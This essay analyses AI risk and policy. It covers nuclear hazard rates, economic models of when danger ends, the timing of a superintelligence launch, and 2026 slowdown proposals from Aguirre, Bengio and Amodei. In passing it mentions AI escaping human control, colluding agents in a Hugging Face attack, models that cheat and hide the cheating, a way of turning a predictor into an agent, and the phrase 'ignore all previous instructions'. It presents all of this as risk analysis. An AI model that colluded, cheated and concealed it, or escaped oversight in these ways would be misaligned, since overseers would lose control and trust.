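Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for judging whether a dangerous period ends, because no other technology has given people the power to destroy civilisation for so long. People have had 81 years to look for faults in how they handle these weapons.

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan called such a passage the "time of perils". He imagined that many civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves, and that some learn to limit what they do with it and survive, while others perish. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), dates the start of humanity's time of perils to the first nuclear test, in July 1945. He thinks our power has outgrown our wisdom, and that the period will end either in catastrophe or in "existential security", when the risk is low and stays low.

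The 1945 test carried a step risk and began a state risk. Some of the physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated beforehand that it could not. That danger ended within moments, but the state risk, nuclear war, has lasted ever since.

### Warheads and false alarms

The Federation of American Scientists' regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen to 12,187 by the start of 2026. Most of the fall came in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

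The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports that the total fell by 144 in the latest year, while the number that armed forces could use rose by 141, to 9,745. That was the ninth annual rise in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). About 2,100 warheads are on high alert. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, thinks new warheads will probably soon outnumber dismantled ones, which would make the total rise too.

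New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. According to The Washington Times (2026), Russia could deploy more warheads by fitting more to each missile as it modernises, and the United States could do so by loading more onto its existing launchers or reactivating empty ones.

Warhead counts are a poor guide to the hazard rate, though. The world had fewer than half as many warheads in 1962 as in 1986, yet 1962 was probably the more dangerous year. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships that were dropping practice depth charges, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly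 decided it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. SIPRI now reports growing uncertainty about how far states are building AI into the systems that command nuclear forces. Using AI there might make it harder for an officer to overrule a false alarm as Petrov did.

Nobody has fought a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the hazard rate had averaged 4% a year, the chance of such a record would be exp(−3.08), or about 5%. At 1% a year it would be 46%. So the record is good evidence against a very high rate, but not against 1% a year, and at that rate the chance of avoiding nuclear war for another 200 years is only 14%. (Not every nuclear war would end civilisation. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about one in 1,000, against one in ten for AI.)

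The annual risk of nuclear war probably fell when the Cold War ended, but not to its pre-1945 level, and it may now be rising. This looks more like a lasting risk that was highest early on than a temporary period of danger. Political changes reduced the risk, and they can increase it again.

### Safety as a luxury

The time-of-perils view needs a reason for the danger to fall and stay low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner remark that people have defended this view surprisingly little, given its importance, and they offer an economic reason. They argue that poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need what these produce, while richer societies can more easily give some of it up.

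In their model, A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume, and x is the share of this that they do consume. They sacrifice the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for systems that detect new diseases. Consumption is therefore C = A × x, and the hazard rate is

h = k × A^α × x^β.

Here k is a constant, α measures how sharply the danger grows with technology, and β measures how sharply it falls when people consume a smaller share of what they could.

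Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. With these values, if technology doubles and people go on consuming everything, the hazard rate doubles too. If they keep their old standard of living instead, x halves, and the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2 × (½)² = ½. Growth can reduce the danger without making people poorer only when β is greater than α. Otherwise people can make themselves safer only by consuming less and less, until their lives are no longer worth protecting.

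Whether people choose safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each time consumption doubles, one more dollar's worth of it matters 2^γ times less. Imagine a planner who makes the best choice for everybody. The planner raises consumption until another 1% would add exactly as much welfare as the extra danger takes away, which happens when

h = C^(1−γ) / (β × V),

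where V is the value of civilisation's future. While people are poor, this formula gives a higher hazard than their technology creates even when they consume everything. So they spend nothing on safety, and the danger grows with technology. Once technology becomes more dangerous than the formula allows, they start to pay for safety, and the result depends on γ:

- **γ above 1.** C^(1−γ) shrinks as people get richer, while V levels off. The hazard rate falls by a steady percentage each year, the area under the curve is finite, and civilisation has a chance of lasting.
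- **γ equal to 1.** The hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow.
- **γ below 1.** C^(1−γ) and V grow at the same pace, so the hazard rate settles at a constant level and catastrophe comes sooner or later.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, in line with estimates from macroeconomics. Their simulation starts in 1949 and has a hazard rate of 0.1% a year today. The rate begins to fall around 2049, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely from now. The hazard rate follows a very wide hump. Its long-run decline is 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve, and somebody living through that would reasonably call it a plateau. They chose some of the figures to make the illustration clear, so the dates are not forecasts.

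The mechanism can also fail if technology speeds up and safety policy doesn't. Suppose laws and institutions improve at a pace that doesn't depend on technology, so that the hazard rate is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the total risk over all time is finite, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and that chance falls to zero. This is a reason to worry if AI speeds up research much more than lawmaking.

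The nuclear record also fits the model poorly. The world is much richer than it was in the 1990s, yet the number of usable warheads is rising and all nine nuclear states are modernising their forces. These states spend a great deal on threatening one another, an expense a single planner would not have.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts there is good reason to believe in a time of perils, and has shown how much depends on whether there is one. Many people argue that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important because the risk is so high. Thorstad replies in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that high risk tends to weaken the argument.

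Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …, or 4 more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises that to 4.1. The same proportional cut would also add a tenth of a century if the risk were 1% in every century. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but there is also less future to save, because humanity will probably go extinct in some later century anyway.

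The same cut adds more if the danger passes. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, the cut adds 20 centuries. If the risk falls only to 1%, the cut adds 2 centuries. If it falls to 0.1% but only after ten centuries at 20%, the cut adds less than 3. So the argument depends on the risk falling soon, falling very low, and staying there. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls this a questionable assumption.

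The objection is strong against anyone who cares mainly about the distant future, but it has no force against the simpler worry that people alive today might die. With eight billion people in the world, cutting the chance of extinction from 20% to 18% saves 160 million lives on average, whatever happens in later centuries.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their current model answers Thorstad's criticism of an earlier draft. Their model gives a reason for the hazard rate to fall towards zero, but a rate that takes 170 years to halve falls slowly. In the 2020 version, Aschenbrenner acknowledged that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly.

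### Would advanced AI bring security?

The usual reply to Thorstad is that AI will quickly reduce the danger. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. If so, the time of perils might end within years of its arrival.

People had similar hopes for the atom bomb. The United States was the only country to have it from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it proposed putting the most dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb, so even the United States did not gain lasting security from its monopoly on the most powerful weapon of the time.

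A superintelligence might do better than nuclear weapons, which can only threaten, because it could also inspect, advise and invent defences. But it would have to be trustworthy from the start, protect people from rival systems and from one another, and keep doing so through every later upgrade. It would also need enough power to stop anyone from building a dangerous weapon, and whoever controlled it could rule everyone else. A permanent tyranny might itself count as an existential catastrophe.

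The reply may be true, but it depends on the most dangerous step going well. It also probably overstates the benefit. An AI that cut the risk from 20% a century to 1% would greatly benefit everyone alive, but Thorstad calculates that it would still leave a fairly short future.

### What a year of delay is worth

If a successful launch of advanced AI would end other dangers, then delaying it has a cost. Let s be the chance that some other catastrophe happens during the delay, and r the risk of the launch itself. Then

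total risk = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − r).

Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk, and that a year of safety work would cut this to 15% but expose the world to a 2% background risk. The total risk with the delay is 1 − 0.98 × 0.85, or 16.7%, so the delay is worth it. The delay would break even if the safety work cut the launch risk only to about 18.4%.

The same sum shows when to stop waiting. The table assumes that each further year also removes a quarter of the remaining launch risk.

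| Years of delay | Risk of the launch | Chance of another catastrophe first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 2% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 11.3% | 4.0% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 7.8% | 13.6% |
| 6 | 3.6% | 11.4% | 14.6% |
| 11 | 0.8% | 19.9% | 20.6% |

Four years is best, and after eleven years the delay has done more harm than good.

The background risk should include only the dangers that a successful launch would end. If half of the 2% annual risk comes from nuclear arsenals that would still exist afterwards, a one-year delay adds only about 1% of risk, and the break-even launch risk rises to 19.2%. The total also combines two kinds of catastrophe, which makes sense only if they are equally bad. If only extinction counts, 2% a year is very high. At 0.1% a year, the figure in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a one-year delay would be worth it if it cut the launch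 risk from 20% to below 19.92%.

### Bostrom's version

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing considers only people now alive, and its background risk is high because it counts ordinary deaths. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery that may kill a patient who will otherwise die of the disease, and he rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. Such a patient might sensibly wait a short time for a better surgeon.

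He adds the years people can expect to live before the launch to those they can expect afterwards, and looks for the launch date that makes the sum largest. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, because people have about 40 years left on average) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If safety work reduces the launch risk p at a continuous rate r, the best moment to launch is when p has fallen to

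p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

When safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, r is 0.105 and the threshold is about 18.6%. Binder's formula for launching superintelligence has almost the same form, but it uses an extinction rate of 0.1% a year in place of the ordinary death rate and gives a threshold of about 1%. Almost all of the difference comes from whether ordinary deaths count against waiting.

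Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. Some of them are below.

| Yearly cut in launch risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and usually pointless if it is very slow. The results also depend on other assumptions. For example, if people value each future year 3% less than the year before it, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years.

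In a more detailed version, the risk falls during the pause after AGI arrives, at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work removes 5% of it each year until AGI arrives, the best pause is about nine months. If the arrival of AGI also doubles the death rate, for example through wars or new weapons, the best pause is less than four months. The shorter pause makes sense only if the launch would end those dangers.

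Bostrom also considers using safety tests to set the launch date. In one scenario, tests double the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the pause by two years and slightly raise the risk. In both scenarios, people do better on average, as long as whoever is in charge is willing to act on a bad result.

All of this assumes somebody can choose the date. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret programmes, or come too early and use up people's willingness to pause later. In the discussion under the paper, he said he wouldn't argue that counting only people now alive is the correct standpoint. He had taken the wider view in 2003 and shown that even a very long delay can be best for humanity as a whole if it lowers the risk of extinction.

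## Proposals to stop short of general AI

Bostrom tries to calculate the best date to launch superintelligence, but other researchers ask whether anyone has to launch it. If the danger comes with the passage from narrow to general AI, people could stop partway and use only systems they know how to control. The main proposals disagree about which part of the passage to leave out.

### Aguirre's gates

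In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) takes the letters in AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to act without direction, generality is the range of tasks a system can take on, and intelligence is how well it does them. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but narrow and weak. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is extremely capable at Go but can do nothing else. Aguirre thinks systems like these cause the least trouble.

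Systems that are strong in two of the properties need more care. One example is a self-driving car, and Waymo's record suggests that a capable, autonomous but narrow system can be safe. Another is a brilliant adviser that only answers questions. Aguirre wants to keep the "gates" closed to full AGI, which he defines as a system that has all three properties at or above the level of top human experts. Such a system could replace people completely, and nobody could predict or reliably stop it. He also sees some danger in a single narrow system, and would put an expert virology model under stricter rules even if it only answered questions.

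Aguirre proposes two hard limits on computing power. No more than 10^27 arithmetic operations should go into any AI output, including those used in training, and no system should run at more than 10^20 operations a second. The first limit is about 50 times the roughly 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. AlphaFold took roughly a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, so the limit would not affect narrow scientific models of that size.

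The second limit restricts how fast an AI system can think. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used between 10^21 and 10^22 operations on each of a set of abstract puzzles that people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. To keep pace with a person, it would have needed about 10^20 operations a second. Under the limit, a system that needed as much computation as o3 to reason could think about as fast as a human, but not a thousand times faster.

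Fixed limits on computing power weaken as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing power needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, then after five years 10^27 operations would achieve what once took about 98 times as many, and the limit would have to fall from 10^27 to roughly 10^25 to keep the same abilities out of reach. Aguirre accepts that the limits might have to fall and could eventually become useless, but he wants to use them to gain time.

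Enforcement would rely on the chips, which only a handful of companies can make. A chip could be built to stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed its permission, and the regulator could also check roughly where it is. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a chip's reply to a coded message arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender.

These limits are mainly meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre doubts that they would stop AGI unless they were very low, so he relies on the law to do that. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, and in some cases their executives would face criminal charges. Developers who could show that a system was weak, narrow or passive would face only the ordinary rules.

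### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI and the first author of the *International AI Safety Report*, proposes building general AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. They count narrowness as one way of limiting intelligence. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be general and highly intelligent but could do little except answer questions.

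It has two parts. One, the world model, proposes theories to explain the data. It weights each theory by how well it predicts the data, multiplied by a factor that halves for every extra bit needed to write the theory down. If two theories fit equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1,024 times less weight. The other part answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(Y | X, theory),

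where X is the question with its context and Y is a possible answer. Suppose that two theories fit equally well, and that a new drug has a 20% chance of damaging the liver on one theory and no chance on the other. A model that had settled on the second theory would report no risk. Averaging gives 10%, which is enough to make a doctor careful.

An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing, so it may pick up human aims such as self-preservation. Scientist AI's training data would present most text only as a record that somebody wrote it, and the model would have to estimate whether the text is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio set up to build the system, gives the example of a user who types "ignore all previous instructions". The model would treat this only as evidence that someone had written those words.

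LawZero also wants to prevent self-fulfilling predictions. A Brazilian footballer who cared only about predicting the World Cup correctly could predict that Brazil would lose and then play badly. To avoid such behavior, training rewards the predictor only for fitting a fixed set of data, never for anything that happens after people read its answers. Before releasing an answer, a separate program has the predictor estimate how much the release would raise the chance of harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe will produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of working but estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user learns this, so the program withholds the answer.

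Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the idea into a mathematical safety argument. They sort all possible predictors into groups by how well they score in training, and derive the bound

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

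Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The team argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, which a predictor would almost never give by accident. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards the harm. The argument about R is less convincing for predictors that score very well, because they must already contain detailed models of how people deceive one another. The team also have no finished algorithm for separating claims from facts, only an outline. And if the data contain no sign of a hazard, an honest predictor will miss it.

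If Bengio is right, general ability is not dangerous in itself. Developers could build a system with superhuman predictive ability without increasing the risk of losing control, as long as nobody gave the system goals.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offered an earlier alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of specialised services. A company that wanted a new medicine might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict side effects and a third to plan the trials, while people decided what to pass from one to the next. No single service would need a long-term goal or information about the whole project.

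Drexler thought that AI services could improve AI by designing and testing other services. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, because they could produce a new service for any new task. In his view, recursive self-improvement does not require a machine with the goal of improving itself, and the danger comes from people who misuse the services or combine them into an agent.

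### Do tools turn into agents?

All three proposals have to explain why people would be content with tools. An agent that does a job is usually worth more than a tool that explains how to do it. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, describes a chief executive whose competitors use AGI to make faster decisions. The executive gets an AGI too, and its advice is so consistently good that the executive's job becomes just approving it.

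A tool is also easy to convert into an agent. Bengio and colleagues (2025) explain how someone could do this with Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting back what happened. A short program can run this loop, and a better predictor makes a better agent. Aguirre admits that developers who push hard on any one of his three properties tend to raise the other two. He suggests training models to be poor planners, or to avoid answering questions about what to do.

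Bengio and colleagues reply that much of the most valuable work doesn't need an agent. In science, a predictor could pick out the experiments for which its leading theories predict different results, and people could run them. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits for agents if AI can deliver cures and discoveries this way. If somebody builds an agent anyway, a copy of Scientist AI that is at least as capable could check each of the agent's actions and block the risky ones. But they stress that no technical measure will be enough without laws and treaties.

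Aguirre's reply is to make agents expensive by holding companies liable for the damage their agents do. Suppose that a company would earn $300 million more from an agent than from a tool, but that the agent has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a company that had to pay for it would choose the tool. But a company worth only $10 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is $100 million, which is less than the extra earnings, and it would build the agent. His plan therefore relies more on threatening executives with prison, or letting a judge halt a project, than on fines. He concedes that liability can't prevent harm on the largest scale and that regulators will have to.

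Neither reply shows that tools would stay tools if people were left to choose. Keeping them that way would take enforcement, and the designs help mainly by making the rules easier to obey.

### Can narrow systems add up to a general one?

Safe components may be unsafe in combination. Bengio warned in a 2025 paper that narrow AIs could collude, and the 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues covers only a single predictor, leaving interacting predictors for later work.

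Aguirre accepts that a combination of tools could be both very general and very capable, but he thinks it could still be safe if people can follow what passes between the parts. A single large model is opaque, but a system in which a language model writes a plan, ordinary software checks it and a person signs it has places where someone can step in. He also adds up the computing power used to train every model that contributed to an output, so a developer can't avoid the limit by splitting a system into pieces. Ten models that each took 2 × 10^26 operations to train would be legal separately, but an output that drew on all of them would count as 2 × 10^27, twice the limit.

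Drexler thought developers could readily avoid collusion by using systems that differed in design, training and information, because these would have no common aim and could check one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did collude, but this is weak evidence against his view, since nearly all were copies of one model. Nobody has run a comparable test on a large collection of specialised systems from different developers.

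The harder problem is that people have strong reasons to remove the human checks between services. Work slows down whenever a person has to read and approve something, and a general agent can pass results from one service to the next instead, as it already can in biology.

### Is it too late?

Aguirre's March 2025 essay described general AI as mostly a fairly loyal assistant that seldom acted alone, but noted that companies were turning to autonomous agents. The break-ins showed that by the summer of 2026, general models already had the autonomy he had hoped to keep out of them.

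He could reply that his gate is still ahead, because current models fail at a lot of ordinary work. But when he said that people could probably manage AI tools, he was referring to systems about as powerful as those of early 2025. The models of late 2026 are well past that and still short of full AGI, so they fall in a range that he neither forbids outright nor expects to be easy to manage. Their abilities are also so uneven that a regulator would struggle to say when one had all three properties in full strength.

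His limits remain a proposal. A 2023 US executive order included a weaker version of his reporting rule, requiring developers to register training runs above 10^26 operations, but the government had rescinded it by the time he wrote. Even those who called for a slowdown in the autumn of 2026 asked for less than he does.

Drexler's picture has partly come true. Thousands of specialised AI tools now exist, but the leading companies sell general agents that operate such tools, not collections of tools that work without a general agent.

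Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, found that LawZero, the organisation behind Scientist AI, had about 40 staff in July and had not settled on a final product. LawZero's immediate goal was a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and testing core parts of the system at scale. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes experiments that would test the safety argument's assumptions, and reports that LawZero is also researching agents built on top of the predictor.

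In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio has since said that the Hugging Face attack made him expect trouble sooner and that LawZero has moved to goals it can reach earlier. It now wants to show that AI can be trained without almost systematically teaching it to cheat and hide the cheating. Bengio also wants to stop the advance to more capable systems, mainly by cutting the computing power used to train them. A guardrail for other companies' agents could be useful much sooner than a complete Scientist AI, but it would leave the agents running.

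## The 2026 proposals to slow down

Bengio wants companies to stop building more capable systems, but Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic builds some of the most capable ones, wants the industry to continue more slowly. He accepts that the passage to general AI is dangerous, but thinks people can get through it if they take enough time to find and fix faults. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and says that the right choices can make the risks very small. He calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", so he seems to expect the hazard rate to peak and then fall rather than stay high.

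### How Amodei came to call for a slowdown

In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay whose title compares the present to a stage people grow out of. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, reports that Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans within two years and doubted that our institutions were mature enough for it. Amodei warned about biological weapons, AI that escapes human control, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Kahn treated his economic remedies, such as a tax on AI companies' profits, as the most newsworthy.

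Anthropic went further in June. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* reports that the company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for the government to have the power to block the deployment of models that carry a significant risk of catastrophe. By September Amodei was himself calling for a slowdown, citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing part in building its own successors.

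METR's work inside Anthropic later supported the second reason. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do go wrong in ways that matter, so researchers can find out how it happens. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two on alignment before models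 reach critical levels of ability.

Research from 2026 supports his view that studying current models is valuable. Nobody could have learned from a 2023 model what Anthropic learned by replaying Mythos 5's attack, or what the o3 experiments showed about graders. But the same argument could justify waiting longer to slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that extra time is worth more late in the transition, when haste is most dangerous and more capable AI can help with the research. It also gives reasons to start early. A government that plans to slow down later might change its mind, or might still be debating whether AI had reached the threshold after it had passed a more dangerous one.

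### The measures

The September plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they could report incidents and check that companies keep any promise to slow down. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with their governments' help where the law hinders such agreements. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

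Anthropic took the first step alone, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to follow. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that the companies have not given the evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block dangerous training or releases, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He describes recursive self-improvement as a range. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, and no human understands the process. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far.

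Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the abilities of later ones. The company could still test the new model and use it for safety research. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. WPXI reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and building restricted computing clusters that should make its models harder to steal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the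 release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

### How much time the measures would buy

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the delays. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

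If a new model can't be used for research for 75 days, the speed-up it brings comes 75 days late, which delays full automation by roughly as much. The delays accumulate, because slower research delays the next model, which is then held back too. Delaying one training run has much less effect, because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and can use the improvements when the run starts.

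The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on generous assumptions. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's rule covers only models with significantly greater abilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes the company keeps to it throughout the transition, but Anthropic has announced only an experiment.

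The effect of the delays also depends on how much AI speeds up research. Naam's objection to forecasts based on benchmarks applies here too, and Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* gives an economic reason to doubt that full automation is close: each further advance in AI has cost more than the last. If the doubters are right, a waiting period will have little effect, but companies will also lose little by not using a model that hardly helps. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage of the rule, which would slow research most if AI were speeding it up dangerously.

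Even a short delay may be worthwhile. In an illustrative example, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if the United States goes at full speed, and at about 40% if it regulates while staying ahead of China. If regulating took a year and the benefit were spread evenly, each month would remove about 3 percentage points of risk. By the earlier calculation, a background hazard of 2% a year adds less than 0.2 points for each month of delay. These numbers are guesses, but a two-month delay would do more harm than good only if the benefit were many times smaller.

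### Slow down or stop

Olle Häggström compares the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After the November essay, he says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have written 85, and that the driver needs to stop the car.

He supposes that six more generations of Claude will bring AI to the point where nobody can stop it. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. This overstates the delay, because people and older models would keep doing research during the waits, which is why Lifland's estimates for the 14-day wait are shorter.

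Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* explains that companies don't hold back because doing so gives rivals time to win their customers, investors and best researchers. OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

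If the leading companies are only a few months apart, one that stops alone delays the danger by a few months at most, unless its example persuades others to stop. Häggström hopes it would, and supports stopping unilaterally as a way to raise awareness. An agreement among all the leading companies would do much more.

Lifland and the AI Futures Project want such an agreement to include China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a long international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens the project's plan for such an agreement to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set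 aside politics and greed. Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Zvi.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he doesn't want to lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

His argument about China is hard to reconcile with his hope for an extra year or two for alignment. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, which he puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

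The lead may be longer than it looks, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that these companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they had nobody to follow. The AI Futures Project also thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. On these estimates, the United States could stop for about a year before losing its lead, which is the shortest time Amodei wants and much less than Lifland thinks necessary.

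Governments may still refuse to use that year. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no argument for his belief that companies can build AI safely. Amodei promises to stop if he ever loses that belief, but Mowshowitz sees no reason to expect that he would notice in time. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, his dispute with the AI Futures Project is mainly about what governments will agree to; otherwise, it is about how dangerous AI is and how much people would lose without further AI progress.

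### Regulatory capture, or just unworkable?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has attacked the proposals from the other side. In August he said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI" (Kahn 2026), referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they protect it instead, for example by keeping out competitors.

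The suspicion is reasonable. Mint asks what market leader wouldn't want its competitors to stop trying to catch up. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record, and WPXI reports that its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. Shares rise for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss.

But several of the proposals would be odd choices for a company seeking protection from competitors. The waiting period applies to much stronger models, so it would restrict the leader first. Amodei has argued for sparing smaller companies, according to Lawfare. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from being sued. Anthropic might still gain from some of the rules, because tests and resident evaluators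 have fixed costs that would be a heavier burden for a company that has only just caught up. That is a reason to write the rules carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

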